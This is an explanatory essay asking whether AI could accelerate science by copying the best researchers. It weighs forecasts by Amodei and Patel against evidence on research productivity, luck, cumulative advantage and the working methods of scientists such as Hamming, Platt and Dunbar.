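# Can AI speed up science by working the way the best researchers do?

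## What would it mean for AI to copy the best researchers?

In most fields of science and engineering, a small group of researchers produces a large share of the results that others use, although scholars still dispute how much of this is due to skill and how much to luck. Universities and companies try to benefit by hiring these researchers and giving them students and equipment, but they cannot increase their number. A great chemist works for perhaps forty years, on a few problems at a time, and passes on only part of what they know.

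Software has no such limit, since anyone with the hardware can run a second copy. If a program could do research the way the best researchers do, a laboratory could run thousands of copies at once, day and night, each working faster than a person. Many of the more dramatic forecasts about AI and science rest on some version of this idea. In *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) list a few of these forecasts before questioning them: a cure for cancer, a doubled human lifespan, and a century of progress within a decade.

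### Models, agents and the research loop

Most of these systems are built on a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of about three quarters of a word, and by itself it can only take in text and produce text in response.

An AI agent is a language model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as code, search or laboratory software. A program gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes out an action, such as a command that starts a simulation. The program runs the command and returns the result, and the model reads it and writes its next action. This continues until the model reports that it has finished or somebody stops it. An agent can also start other agents and divide the work among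 them.

One would want such an agent to carry out the research loop, the cycle of choosing a question, proposing an answer, testing it, reading the result and deciding what to do next. In *AI in Science*, the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) describe a drug-discovery team going through a version of this loop. The team notices that no known molecule binds to a malfunctioning protein (the question), works out which family of small molecules might contain one that does (the idea), picks specific candidates (the design) and measures in the laboratory whether they bind (the test). Real teams return to earlier steps, for instance to refine a question that yields no ideas.

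Some parts of the loop come with a verifier, which is something that checks an answer quickly and reliably, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a benchmark score. An agent with a verifier can try a thousand answers and keep the one that passes. But a verifier checks an answer only against the question people set. Lean, a widely used software proof checker, confirms that each step of a proof follows the rules of logic. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, mention a theorem in kinetic theory that passed Lean's check but was empty, because the class of objects it concerned contained only the zero function. A human reviewer caught the problem. Nothing comparable to Lean exists for judging whether a theorem or an experiment was worth doing.

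### The proposal in its strongest form

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave the fullest optimistic version in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment or people through a computer. The machines that trained it could then run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Fortune (2026) reported that in a January 2026 essay, Amodei put such systems as little as one to two years away.

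Having many fast, clever machines does not guarantee fast science, so Amodei uses biology to argue that they could speed it up. He argues that a few major discoveries, perhaps one a year, arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. These are typically tools, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than random search. Many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the bacterial immune system, but they took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing. Successful projects were often scrappy ones that nobody had thought promising, so money does not seem to have been the main constraint. Since many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, researchers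 could pursue them in parallel.

Amodei concludes from this that powerful AI could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold and give biology 50 to 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 to 10 years, an acceleration factor of ten. He presents these figures as guesses, and is very sceptical of a hundred years' progress in a single year, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

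In *What fully automated firms will look like* (January 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google with a million AI engineers equivalent to Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of its most celebrated, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". (Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down.) The firm would pay once to train such an engineer and spread the cost over every copy, so it could afford an education that no human could get, with doctorates in every relevant field and intimate knowledge of every system the company relies on. It could also copy a whole team that had worked well together. Patel is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. He is writing about future machines that can do almost anything a person can, and does not propose simulating Dean or Shazeer themselves.

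### Emulation, amplification and substitution

Talk of AI that works like a great scientist runs together several ways in which a machine might speed research up.

Emulation means building or training an AI system to follow the methods or judgement of human researchers. An early and very literal example is the robot scientist Adam, which King's team built in the 2000s to study yeast genes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how it worked. Adam stored background knowledge about yeast and several competing hypotheses as statements in logic. It chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots, interpreted the data, revised the probability of each hypothesis and started again. According to King, it was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. But Adam followed the textbook scientific method,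 which any competent biologist knows, and it is much harder to specify what makes a biologist exceptional.

AI can also emulate a whole institution. The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI and two universities, generates ideas, writes and runs the code to test them, drafts a paper and reviews it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that such a pipeline could one day "mimic the human scientific community".

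Amplification leaves researchers in charge and relieves them of other work, so that good researchers can do more of what they do well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes this among the company's own staff. People set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, while agents write code, monitor experiments and fix infrastructure faults. By mid-August 2026, the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work; before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. High-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents wrote. The 3.1 figure measures effort rather than results, and OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind such metrics.

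With substitution, the AI reaches the result by a method no person would use. The standard example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. To find a protein's structure, a biologist usually has to prepare a sample, measure it and interpret the measurements, which can take years. AlphaFold learned the relation between sequence and shape from existing data, and King observes that networks of this kind often predict accurately without the explicit theories that scientists have traditionally favoured. The AlphaFold database covers more than 200 million proteins. People chose the problem, the training data and the measure of success, but the program does not imitate the working habits of any great crystallographer.

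Many systems mix these routes. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 of its agents had, in 88 hours, produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Gusev and Bernal Neira put the run's output at about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 100 billion words. The agents produced a proof, as mathematicians ordinarily do, but they searched on a scale that no mathematics department could have matched.

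### What "faster science" can mean

The claim that AI speeds up science may refer to hours saved on a task, papers written, discoveries made or the pace of a whole field. People often offer evidence for one of these as if it were evidence for another. Hours are the easiest to measure, since you can time a researcher writing an analysis script with and without a model. Papers are also easy to count, but nobody has a good count of discoveries, meaning results that others come to rely on. The pace of a field is even harder to measure, because it is how quickly the field approaches its goal, such as a treatment for a disease.

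Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, has described it as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". Blekhman quotes this line in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* to push back against it. The figure measures time saved on one task, at about five years of a student's work for each of 200 million proteins. That arithmetic is fair, but biology did not advance by anything close to a billion years.

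The number of papers can likewise grow without a matching increase in progress. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite early measurements in which AI use is associated with 36 to 60% more preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* summarises a study in which scientists who use AI write more papers, attract more citations and win promotion sooner, while AI-assisted research as a whole concentrates on a smaller set of topical questions. These are correlations, and ambitious scientists may simply be quicker to take up AI. Kapoor and Narayanan call the general pattern the "production-progress paradox".

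A hypothetical example shows how much the measures can differ. Twenty laboratories study a muscle-wasting disease in mice. Each runs one project at a time, and a project takes a working year of 50 weeks, with 20 weeks of reading, coding, analysis and writing and 30 weeks of waiting for the mice to age. Every project produces a paper, and one in twenty produces a real discovery, a new drug target. The field relies on a single clinic to test whether a target matters in patients. The clinic runs one trial at a time, and each trial takes three years.

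Now suppose AI doubles the speed of all the desk work. A project takes 40 weeks instead of 50, so the field completes 25 a year instead of 20 and publishes a quarter more papers. Discoveries rise by less, because the five additional projects are ones the laboratories previously thought weren't worth doing. If those succeed half as often as the rest, the field goes from 1 discovery a year to 1.125. The clinic still tests one target every three years, choosing from about 3.4 candidates instead of 3, so patients notice almost no difference. The numbers would be quite different if somebody built a second clinic, or in a field that needs neither mice nor patients, such as much of mathematics.

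### The claims the proposal needs

In the form that Amodei and Dwarkesh Patel give it, the proposal works only if all of the following are true.

Claim 1: The best researchers are better than the rest because of something a machine could copy, such as a method, a habit or a kind of judgement.

Claim 2: AI can copy it.

Claim 3: Copying it removes what limits progress.

The repeated success of the same few people doesn't show that their advantage can be copied. It could come from skill, but it could also come from a well-equipped laboratory, a famous name, first pick of the students, or an early stroke of luck that brought all of these. An AI system could not copy a researcher's reputation. Amodei's point about scrappy, unpromising projects partly answers this objection, since those projects had few such advantages. But his essay also notes that promising directions, such as the work behind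 mRNA vaccines, often waited years for support from the scientific community, which seems to strengthen the objection. In such cases the talented person and the idea were already there but lacked a backer, so more people like that might only have meant more rejected grant applications.

Whether AI can copy the best researchers depends on what makes them better. Agrawal and colleagues put most weight on judgement, in which they include sensitivity to context, the weighing of conflicting aims and an eye for causes and analogies. Part of judgement is research taste, the ability to tell in advance which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. They treat judgement as the part of a scientist's ability that is hardest to emulate and assume that it will stay hard for about ten years. They also quote the philosopher William Whewell, who held that the sagacity of discoverers "cannot be taught".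 If scientists cannot teach it to their students, they probably cannot write it down for a machine either, though a machine might still learn it from examples.

That ten-year assumption dates from September 2025. A year later, Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of off-the-shelf agents a scope, a collection of papers, some computing tools and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. The agents chose their own directions, and within weeks they had written so much that the two researchers estimate a full review would take months. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked. Much of the output appears to be incremental, like most of a working scientist's output. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that AI can copy much of what an ordinary theorist does, but weaker evidence about exceptional theorists.

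As for what limits progress, Agrawal and colleagues borrow an equation from growth economics that makes the issue fairly precise:

new ideas per year = ω × A × S

Here A is the stock of existing ideas, S is the number of scientists, and ω is their productivity, which is how well they generate questions, ideas and designs multiplied by how well they test them. Running copies of an excellent researcher raises S, and it also raises ω if the copies are better than the average scientist. A thousand times as many scientists would produce a thousand times as many ideas, but only if each additional scientist had a bench, samples and a share of everything else that testing requires, which a copy in a data centre does not have. Amodei accepts that the speed of living cells, missing data and the law, among other things, would hold back even a country of geniuses. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Agrawal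 and colleagues contrast with Amodei, thought in 2024 that large advances from changing the process of science were unlikely within ten years. He left them out of his forecast that AI would raise productivity across the economy by at most 0.66% over the decade.

Only emulation of the best researchers depends on all of these claims. Amplification doesn't require a copy, because the good researcher is still doing the research. It only requires that routine work was taking up time that person would otherwise have spent well. Substitution still has to relieve whatever limits the field, but it doesn't depend on why some scientists outperform others. For example, AlphaFold would predict protein shapes just as well if all crystallographers had been equally gifted.

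## How unequal are researchers' outputs, and how much of the gap is luck?

The oldest evidence that a few researchers do much of the work comes from counting papers. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka found that, within a field, the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1 over n squared. For every 100 authors who write one paper, about 25 write two, 11 write three and only one writes ten. For authors with up to ten papers, Lotka's law works out like this:

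| Papers per author | Authors | Papers in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 11 | 33 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 6 to 10 | 9 | 67 |
| All | 155 | 294 |

The 13 authors with five or more papers make up 8% of this group and wrote 30% of its papers. The table leaves out authors with more than ten papers, and including them would make the concentration greater. The exponent varies somewhat between disciplines.

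In 1963 Derek de Solla Price, who studied the growth of science, proposed a simpler rule: half of the papers in a field come from the square root of the number of authors. Ten authors out of 100 would write half the papers, and so would 100 out of 10,000. Studies in several disciplines have contradicted Price's law, and Lotka's law generally fits better, though management writers still quote Price's. Price's law also gives absurd results in large fields. If a million authors averaged two papers each, it would require 1,000 of them to average 1,000 papers each.

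Neither law explains why some people write so many more papers than others, and both describe only the number of papers, regardless of how influential each one is.

### Shockley's eight hurdles

In 1957, William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, offered an explanation for why researchers' outputs are so unequal. He had collected publication and patent records for researchers at Bell Laboratories, other large laboratories and university departments. Their output followed a lognormal distribution, which means the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. Most produced little and a few produced an enormous amount. A distribution of this shape can arise when many independent factors multiply, so Shockley looked for factors that might multiply in research.

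He suggested that publishing a paper is like clearing a series of hurdles. According to the blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, the researcher has to:

1. think of a good problem
2. be able to work on it
3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write up
5. write adequately
6. make good use of criticism
7. be determined enough to submit the paper
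8. persist with any changes the journal wants.

If h₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, h₂ the second and so on, then

papers per year ∝ h₁ × h₂ × h₃ × … × h₈

Someone who is 50% better than average at each of the eight abilities will publish about 26 times as much as the average researcher (1.5⁸), without being a genius at any of them. Such people are rare. If the abilities are independent and everyone has an even chance of being above average at each, only one researcher in 256 is even above average at all eight.

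The same arithmetic limits what a tool can do if it helps with only one step. Software that makes a researcher 50% better at writing multiplies output by 1.5, not by 26. The gain may be even smaller, because each factor is a probability and can't exceed one. A researcher who already writes up four-fifths of their worthwhile results can increase their output by at most a quarter with a perfect writing assistant, while one who writes up a tenth of them could increase it tenfold. The tool is most useful to people with one very weak step, and scientists already choose collaborators partly to cover such steps.

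If an AI system has to do every step itself, one serious weakness can cancel out its strengths in this model. Suppose the system is 50% better than the average scientist at seven of the steps but only a twentieth as good at recognising a worthwhile result. Its output is 1.5⁷ × 0.05, or about 0.85 times the average scientist's.

Shockley's model counts papers rather than discoveries, and two of its eight hurdles concern dealing with journals, so a program that kept resubmitting rejected manuscripts would score well without discovering anything. The lognormal curve is also weak evidence for the hurdles because, as several readers of the blog post pointed out, output would become just as lopsided if early success brought money and students, which then brought more success.

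### A personal factor times a random draw

Telling ability from luck requires looking at the order in which a person's good and bad papers arrive. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), studied this order for 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years, selected from 236,884 authors in the *Physical Review* journals. They measured a paper's impact by its citations ten years after publication. They also checked their findings on careers in six other disciplines, including biology, chemistry and economics.

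They found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire. Most scientists publish their most-cited paper in their first 20 years because they write many papers then. When the team shuffled the citation counts among each scientist's papers, the timing looked the same, and they saw no sign that papers got better leading up to the most-cited one.

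Perhaps, then, everyone draws papers from the same lottery and the famous have simply bought more tickets. Sinatra and colleagues tried this model and rejected it, because scientists with one very highly cited paper tend to have well-cited papers in general. They replaced it with what they call the Q-model:

citations of a paper = Q × p

Here p is the project's potential, drawn at random from the same distribution for every scientist. Q is a number specific to each scientist that stays the same from paper to paper. A very famous paper requires both a high Q and a lucky draw, but a scientist with any Q can write an obscure one.

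To estimate Q, the team took the average logarithm of a scientist's citation counts, subtracted the average logarithm of p across all scientists, and converted the result back from logarithms. Logarithms keep one highly cited paper from dominating the estimate. A scientist with 20 papers, each cited 10 times, would have a Q of about 4. If one of those papers had been cited 1,000 times, the scientist's total would be six times as large, but Q would rise only to about 5. Three of the physicists, each with about 100 papers, had Q values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49.

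Q is also fairly stable. For 823 scientists with at least 50 papers, the team estimated Q separately from the first and second halves of each scientist's work. In 95% of cases, the two values differed by no more than chance would produce. Ranking scientists by Q picked out Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations, and ranking them by number of papers did worst.

The team estimates that the variance of log p is 0.93, the variance of log Q is 0.21, and the two are uncorrelated. This implies that Q accounts for roughly 18% of the variation in log citations from one paper to another, and the luck of the draw accounts for the other 82%. Over 20 papers, good and bad draws mostly cancel out, so Q accounts for about 82% of the variation in scientists' average log citations. A record of 20 papers is therefore much better evidence about a scientist than a single famous paper.

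Writing more papers helps scientists with a high Q far more than those with a low Q. According to the model, a scientist with a Q of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers to expect one of them to reach 30 citations. With the same number of papers, a scientist with a Q of 10 can expect their best paper to reach 250 citations. Doubling the number of papers adds about seven citations to the low-Q scientist's best paper and more than 50 to the high-Q scientist's.

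### What Q might be

Q includes anything that stays with a scientist from paper to paper, so it isn't a measure of talent alone. If a researcher reliably chose promising questions, that would raise their Q rather than count as luck, so Q includes research taste as well as technical skill. It also includes the benefits of a rich university or a well-known name. Sinatra and colleagues accept that the mathematics would be the same whatever Q stood for. They looked at career length, decade, discipline and collaborators without finding a simple explanation, and left open how far Q depends on education, institution or gender. The physicists they studied had all stayed in the profession for at least 20 years, so the figures leave out those who quit earlier.

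Some of the consistency may come from how scientists cite. Misprints that spread from one reference list to the next suggest that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers, according to *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021). A paper can therefore become famous largely because people have already cited it. The simplest model of random copying can't explain why the same scientists are repeatedly well cited, but the 2021 paper argues that a modified version could. If so, a high Q wouldn't by itself show that somebody does better science.

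*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) argues that the Q-model captures differences between people but misses how one person's impact changes over time, including spells of unusually successful work. A program trained on everything a scientist wrote might therefore learn from the ordinary years as well as the good ones. The split between a personal factor and a random draw seems general, since it also fits the other creative careers examined in *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019). But artists have reputations too, so the wider evidence doesn't show whether Q mainly reflects skill or reputation.

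### The Matthew effect

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known account of how recognition in science leads to more recognition. In 1968 he named this the Matthew effect, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew that to everyone who has, more will be given. An eminent scientist gets more credit than an unknown one for similar work, and that credit brings money, students and attention for the next project. But talent could explain a string of successes just as well.

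Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, found a way to separate the effect of winning a grant from the effect of being a better researcher to begin with. The main Dutch funder for young scientists ranks applicants for its €250,000 early-career grant and funds everyone above a strict cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off had nearly identical scores, so who got the money was close to chance. Any large difference between them afterwards should therefore come from winning.

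Of the narrow winners, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. This was partly because fewer of the losers applied (40%, compared with 59% of the winners). But the winners who applied also succeeded more often, about 44% of the time compared with 25% for the losers. Over eight years, not counting the original grant, the winners received more than twice as much funding as the losers, a difference of about €180,000. Years later, 28% of the winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the losers.

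Winning the grant changed who got money and posts, but Bol and colleagues found no jump in winners' publications, citations or h-index, which combines the two. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports something similar for medical researchers in the United Kingdom. Winners later raised more research income, but in the sample as a whole their academic output was no different. Women who won did gain citations and influence compared with women who lost, so money or recognition may matter more for some groups than the averages suggest.

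The Dutch effect may be unusually large. Across programmes run by six funders in Canada and Europe, 20% of narrow winners later won a further grant, against 18% of narrow losers, and the wider data from those programmes suggest that winners apply more often rather than that reviewers favour them. Some researchers have suspected that losing helps. *Early-career setback and future career impact* gives several possible reasons: rejection may teach useful lessons, spur people to work harder, or drive out the less determined. If it only drives people out, the remaining group will look stronger even though nobody in it has improved.

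### The "10x" programmer

Engineers have a similar argument over whether the best programmers are ten times as productive as the rest. Much of it goes back to *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968), which tested whether programmers debug faster at a live terminal than when they hand in their code and wait for the results. They were faster at the terminal, but the differences between individuals drew far more attention. There were only twelve programmers, all experienced professionals. The slowest took 170 hours to debug one of the programs and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1.

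Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, went back to the raw data. The 28:1 ratio compares people who worked at a terminal with people who waited two hours for each result. Within either group, the largest gap was 14 to 1. Three of the twelve wrote in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions, instead of the recommended high-level language. Without them, the largest gap was 9.5 to 1.

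That is still roughly tenfold, but it compares the single best person with the single worst, and testing more people can make that ratio almost arbitrarily large. Prechelt instead split each group into a faster and a slower half and compared the typical member of each. He gathered times for 61 software tasks and 614 participants, many of them students. The slower half typically took about twice as long as the faster half, with larger gaps when people had to write a program from scratch. A 1984 field study of 166 professionals at 35 organisations gave a ratio of 1.9.

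These experiments measured how long people took to do a task that someone else had chosen. Some participants probably finished sooner by handing in worse work. The times don't show whether an engineer builds the right thing, or designs it so that colleagues can extend it later. If these abilities multiply as Shockley's hurdles do, a twofold advantage in each of four of them gives a sixteenfold advantage overall. Prechelt's data are good evidence that strong programmers are not commonly ten times faster at a given task, but some could still be worth ten times as much to an employer.

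### What is left to copy

Q has little effect on how any one paper does but a large effect over a career, so there is something persistent to look for. The best candidate for AI to copy is the part of Q that consists of skill and judgement. The rest comes from position and reputation, and nobody has measured how large that share is.

The threshold studies give some reason to think the share is modest, since winning a grant changed careers but did not generally raise citations. But each study compared people who differed by a single award. A scientist who has spent 30 years at a leading laboratory has had many such advantages, and their combined effect could be much larger.

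A machine can't copy a researcher's luck, but it could write more papers and so have more chances of a lucky one. By the estimates of Sinatra and colleagues, the best of 10,000 papers by a scientist of average Q would typically collect about three and a half times as many citations as the best of 100. To do as well with only 100 papers, that scientist would need a Q of about 9, close to the highest of the three physicists. Enough average researchers could therefore match an outstanding researcher's best paper, provided the success of each paper was independent of the others, but thousands of copies of one program might well keep choosing similar projects. Somebody would also have to find the best paper among the 10,000, and citation counts identify it only years after publication.

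## What do the most productive researchers do differently?

If part of a scientist's Q is skill, that skill should show in how they work. Some of the evidence is advice from famous scientists and recordings of leading laboratories. It is detailed but covers few people, nearly all of them successful. The rest comes from the publication records of huge numbers of researchers, which show little about what any of them was thinking.

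### Choosing problems

The best-known advice on choosing problems is *You and Your Research*, a 1986 talk by Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent 30 years at Bell Laboratories. Hamming wanted to know why some of his colleagues did work that people remembered while others who seemed just as clever did not. His main answer was that most scientists don't work on important problems. Over lunch, he asked a group of chemists what the important problems in their field were, and later asked which ones they were working on. When their answers didn't match, he asked why. One of the chemists thought about the question all summer and later became head of his department.

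Hamming also required that an important problem be one somebody could attack. Antigravity would change the world, but he didn't count it as important because nobody had a plausible way to start. He said great scientists keep ten or twenty important problems in mind and drop everything else when a new idea offers a way to attack one of them. A program could easily keep such a list and compare every new paper with it. But it would also have to judge which problems belong on the list and whether a new idea offers a way to attack one. Hamming gave examples of these judgments but no rule for making them.

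Important problems tend to be risky. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) tried to measure whether the risk is worth taking. They took about 6.5 million abstracts in biomedical chemistry and built a network that links two chemicals once a paper has mentioned both. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in new papers repeated known ones, 12.4% joined known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a chemical new to the network. This mix hardly changed over the period, even though untried pairs outnumbered known ones by 22 to 1 in 1983 and by 188 to 1 in 2008.

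Papers that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average. Those with a new link received 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. But a project earns citations only if it produces a paper:

expected citations = chance of publication × average citations once published

Suppose 80% of safe projects end in a paper. To match their expected citations, a project seeking a new link would need to succeed 61% of the time, and one seeking a new chemical 52% of the time. Foster and colleagues think the real success rates are lower, so a scientist who cared only about citations would choose safe projects. They couldn't check these rates because failed projects don't produce papers.

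They also found that winners of 137 scientific prizes had introduced new chemicals more often than typical scientists, and concluded that some people take risks because they hope for exceptional recognition. This fits Hamming's advice, but prize committees see only the risks that succeeded. A well-funded laboratory can also survive more failures than a new one, so some of the risk-taking may result from success.

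### Testing ideas

The biophysicist John Platt thought that the method of testing ideas mattered more than talent or money. Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, argued that molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing perhaps ten times as fast as some other fields because their researchers regularly followed these steps:

1. Think of several alternative hypotheses.
2. Design an experiment whose possible outcomes would each rule out at least one of them.
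3. Carry it out so that the result is clear.
4. Divide what remains into finer hypotheses and start again.

For example, after Watson and Crick proposed that DNA has two strands, biologists could ask whether the strands stay together or separate when a cell divides. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl marked the DNA with a heavier isotope and showed that the strands separate. The method is fast because a good experiment can eliminate many possibilities at once. If each experiment rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, four experiments reduce 16 to one, while testing them one at a time could take 15 experiments.

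Having several hypotheses also keeps scientists from growing too fond of one, a point Platt took from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin. Platt recommended spending half an hour to an hour every day writing out the alternatives and the experiments that would distinguish them. He reported that branching diagrams of such alternatives regularly covered Francis Crick's and Sydney Brenner's blackboards at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge. He also recommended asking, of any theory, what experiment could disprove it.

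Of all the advice from successful scientists, Platt's strong inference is the easiest to turn into software. The robot scientist Adam followed almost the same steps. *Fifty years of J. R. Platt's strong inference* says Platt's message appeals to new scientists because it presents great science as a skill people can learn without superhuman gifts.

The evidence for Platt's method is weak, however. Platt picked his examples and admitted that one can find crucial experiments in every field. He didn't count how often fast and slow fields used the method, and molecular biology may have moved quickly because it had new tools and many unanswered questions. Critics have accused him of idealising his favourite fields and getting some of the history wrong. The method also doesn't supply the hypotheses or the clever experiments, which Platt called "intellectual inventions". If the true explanation isn't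 among the hypotheses, a researcher can eliminate all but one and still be wrong.

Engineers can save time in a similar way by testing the parts of a machine separately. Wilbur Wright divided the problem of flight into wings, power, and balance and steering. He and his brother Orville began with steering, using a kite and then gliders, but their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They had relied on a standard equation:

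lift = k × wing area × speed² × C

Here C depends on the shape and angle of the wing, and k is a constant for air pressure. The brothers suspected that the published values were wrong. That autumn they built a wooden wind tunnel, about six feet long, and tested some 200 small model wings in it in roughly two months, whereas a full-size glider took them most of a year to design, build and fly. They concluded that k was about 0.0033 rather than the accepted 0.005, an error that by itself would overstate lift by half. Their 1902 glider, with longer and narrower wings, flew much as they had calculated, and the tunnel data also helped them design the propellers for their powered aeroplane of 1903.

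The wind tunnel gave the brothers a cheap way to test lift, but they needed hundreds of glides to learn to control an aircraft. Their rival Samuel Langley also tested models, and some of them flew well, but his full-size machine crashed twice in late 1903. Cheap tests help only if they measure what is likely to go wrong at full size, and deciding what that is takes judgement.

### Surprises and analogies

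For *How scientists think*, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year observing four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university, rather than relying on scientists' memories of their work. He followed 19 research projects. He found that much of the new thinking happened aloud in weekly laboratory meetings, so he recorded those and interviewed the presenters before and after. Independent coders then classified the statements in the transcripts.

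In four meetings at one of the laboratories, scientists presented 70 results. They had made predictions for 40 of these, of which 22 came out as expected and 18 were surprises that differed in some way from the prediction. The other 30 came from exploratory experiments. The group discussed each surprising result in about ten exchanges and each expected result in one. Ten of the surprises contradicted the scientists' hypotheses, and eight of those ten led to new hypotheses. The scientists ignored some surprises, mainly early in a project when only a minor assumption was at stake.

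Dunbar recorded one discovery as it happened. A junior researcher had expected immune cells that attack the heart to go only to the heart and those that attack the joints to go only to the joints, but found both types in both places. The lab head asked what the two types had in common. Several colleagues added steps to the argument, and by the end of the meeting they had replaced the single supposed mechanism with two, one that lets the cells into an organ and another that starts the disease.

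Analogies helped in this case, as they often did. The coders found 99 analogies in 16 meetings: 40 to the same organism, 57 to a different organism and only two to anything outside biology. The scientists used those two to explain a point, not to form a hypothesis. This contradicts the popular idea that discoveries come from distant analogies, as in the story that Ernest Rutherford modelled the atom on the solar system. A typical useful analogy compared a gene in the malaria parasite with a similar gene in clams. Scientists found 31 of the 57 analogies to other organisms by searching a database for similar gene sequences, so software was already helping to find analogies in the 1990s.

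Very close analogies may be less useful. A summary of a 2010 talk, titled *Kevin Dunbar*, reports that laboratories making little progress tended to explain findings in the bacterium *E. coli* using only other *E. coli* findings. This is little more than anecdotal evidence because it comes from only four laboratories.

Dunbar had no ordinary laboratories for comparison, so the recordings can't show that following up surprises made these four exceptional. He thought that discoveries came from the same kind of reasoning as routine work. In his view, the four laboratory heads stood out because they chose difficult, risky topics while keeping some safer projects going, which is close to what Hamming said.

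### Unusual combinations

Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, looked for a balance between the familiar and the unfamiliar in 17.9 million papers from all fields. They took every pair of journals in a paper's reference list and asked how often scientists cited that pair together, compared with what would happen if all citations were shuffled at random:

z = (actual count − average count after shuffling) ÷ standard deviation of the shuffled counts

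A positive z means that the pair is conventional, and a negative z means that it is unusual. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*. The team called a paper's core conventional if its median z was in the upper half of all papers. A paper counted as having unusual combinations if the z at its tenth percentile was below zero. They then checked which papers were among the 5% most cited after eight years:

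| | With unusual combinations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional core | 9.11% were hits | 5.82% |
| Less conventional core | 5.33% | 2.05% |

Only about 7% of papers were in the most successful group. The pattern also appeared in other decades and when the team examined 243 fields separately. Papers with three or more authors had unusual combinations 49.7% of the time, compared with 36.1% for papers by one author, which suggests that collaboration is one way to get such combinations.

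These are correlations, and journals are a crude proxy for ideas. Good scientists may just read more widely. If so, a program that added a few unusual references to each of its papers would match the pattern without improving the research.

### Exploring, then concentrating

The same balance may matter over time. Many scientists have a hot streak, a period in which their papers have unusually high impact. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, asked what 20,040 scientists were doing when theirs began. They grouped each scientist's papers into topics by looking for shared references, and measured how widely the work ranged:

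H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ÷ log n

Here pᵢ is the share of papers on topic i, and n is the number of papers. Six papers on six topics give an H of 1, six papers on one topic give 0, and three papers on each of two topics give about 0.39. John Fenn's H was 0.55 before his hot streak and 0.25 during it, when he concentrated on the method of weighing large molecules that won him a Nobel Prize.

Fenn's career was typical in this respect. Hot streaks began 19.2% more often than chance would predict when a scientist moved from exploring to concentrating, so a 10% likelihood would become about 12%. They were less likely than usual when a scientist explored without then concentrating, or concentrated without exploring first. Artists and film directors showed the same pattern.

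Liu and colleagues call the effect modest and the evidence correlational. Causation could easily run the other way, since a scientist who has just made an important discovery will naturally write several more papers about it. Collaborators may also matter. Higashide, Miura and colleagues (2024), in *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science*, found that hot streaks are more common early and late in careers, and that close collaboration accompanies both early and late streaks.

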